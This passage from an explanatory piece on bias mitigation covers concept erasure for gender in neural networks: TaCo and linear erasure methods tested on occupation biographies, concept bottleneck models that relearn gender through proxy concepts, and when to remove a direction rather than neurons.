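A classifier with a single cut-off can still get three of the four pictures right after the filter is removed, and one with several cut-offs gets all four right. Removing the pattern instead makes the two groups look identical, so no classifier can tell them apart.

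The pattern vector doesn't always work this well. Removing it guarantees only that the two groups have the same average activations. Suppose a remaining neuron outputs −2 or 2 for women and −1 or 1 for men. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression finds no difference between the groups, but a classifier that uses the activation's absolute value classifies everyone correctly. The later layers of a deep network are non-linear, so they can do the same.

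Equal averages don't ensure equal treatment, even by a linear final layer. If the logit is this neuron's output and the employer selects everyone above 1.5, half the women and none of the men are selected.

Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, demonstrated the problem using about 440,000 short biographies that language models sorted into 28 occupations. Even after the researchers deleted words such as "he" and "she", a RoBERTa model trained on the cleaned text could identify gender with 90% accuracy, compared with 99% on the original. They then tested three methods designed to hide a concept from linear classifiers. Iterative nullspace projection repeatedly finds a direction that predicts gender and projects it out; in these tests it removed between 100 and 750 dimensions. The other two, RLACE and LEACE, hid gender very well from logistic regression, but a small two-layer neural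 network could still recover it.

Their own method, TaCo (targeted concept erasure), removes components of the activations without assuming that gender lies along one line:

1. Take the model's final activations and reduce them to 20 components with a standard technique such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.
2. Train a non-linear classifier to predict gender from the activations.
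3. Vary each component and measure how much the gender prediction changes. Do the same for the occupation prediction.
4. Delete the components with the highest ratio of importance for gender to importance for occupation.
5. Retrain the final occupation classifier on what remains.

In all four language models tested, TaCo lowered the small neural network's accuracy at predicting gender more than the linear methods did, with a similar loss of accuracy at predicting occupation. Gender remains partly predictable as long as occupation can be predicted, because some occupations have far more women than others. Jourdan and colleagues therefore compared the results with the accuracy of guessing gender from occupation alone.

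The TaCo paper argues that no model can recover what the method deletes, because it destroys the information instead of hiding it. That is true of the deleted components, but the remaining ones may also carry information about gender. The paper says that some components mix gender with occupation. Its evidence that little gender information remains comes from one type of classifier, and a stronger one might find more. Some of the reduction may also come from compressing 768 dimensions into 20, which discards a lot of information before TaCo deletes anything. A comparison with deleting random components would show how much TaCo's ranking of components contributes.

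The tests also measured whether gender is predictable, which isn't the same as whether men and women face equal error rates.

### Relearning a removed concept

A network retrained after removal may learn to get the same information from elsewhere. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) reports this in concept bottleneck models, which should make removal easy. These models first score an image on a list of named concepts, such as "a stove" or "a kitchen", then predict the class from a weighted sum of those scores. If the list contains nothing about gender, the prediction shouldn't be able to depend on gender.

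They trained such a model to recognise 200 activities in about 20,800 photos of people. To measure bias, they guessed each person's gender from the activity the model predicted, then did the same using equally accurate labels whose errors were random. Guesses from the model's predictions were 8.2 percentage points more accurate, only slightly less than the 8.7-point difference for an ordinary classifier built on the same image features. Most of the concepts had nothing to do with gender, so small variations in their scores must have carried the information. In one photo of a person frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction, and the weakest 307 together mattered about as much as the strongest eight.

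Tong and colleagues tried removing the concepts most closely tied to gender, but when they retrained the model, it learned to pass on gender information through other concepts. They then had to set the concepts to zero at test time, with the weights fixed, and this didn't produce strong results either. Keeping only each image's highest-scoring concepts worked better, and adding adversarial debiasing reduced the bias by 28% with a very small loss of accuracy.

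P-ClArC avoids relearning because it involves no retraining. RR-ClArC keeps its penalty active throughout retraining but penalises only the original direction, so the retrained layers can still use proxies that lie in other directions. Adversarial debiasing is the most direct defence because its second network adapts as the encoding of the information changes. An engineer using any of the other methods should check whether the information has returned by training a new, non-linear gender classifier after the repair.

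### When to remove a direction and when to remove neurons

None of these studies compared projection with switching off neurons in the same network, so the choice between them depends mostly on how the network stores the concept. When thousands of neurons share it, projection removes the whole component along the concept's direction and leaves every other dimension intact. Projection also suits a transformer's residual stream. It does less damage when the neurons that encode gender also encode qualifications, provided the example pictures were balanced for qualifications.

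Neurons are the better target when a few of them account for most of the effect on the prediction and do little else. An engineer can find them by testing their effect on error rates, without collecting concept examples. Neuron methods can also detect arrangements that a single direction misses, such as the controlling neuron that Venkatesh and colleagues described.

Among the direction methods, P-ClArC is simple enough to try first, since it needs only one vector and no training and is easy to undo. It failed on VGG-16, so the engineer should measure accuracy for every group before relying on it. If the engineer can retrain the model, RR-ClArC with a pattern vector has performed better, but so far only in tests on collars, timestamps and brightness. The best result for gender is Deep Concept Removal's four-point gain for the worst-off group in CelebA.
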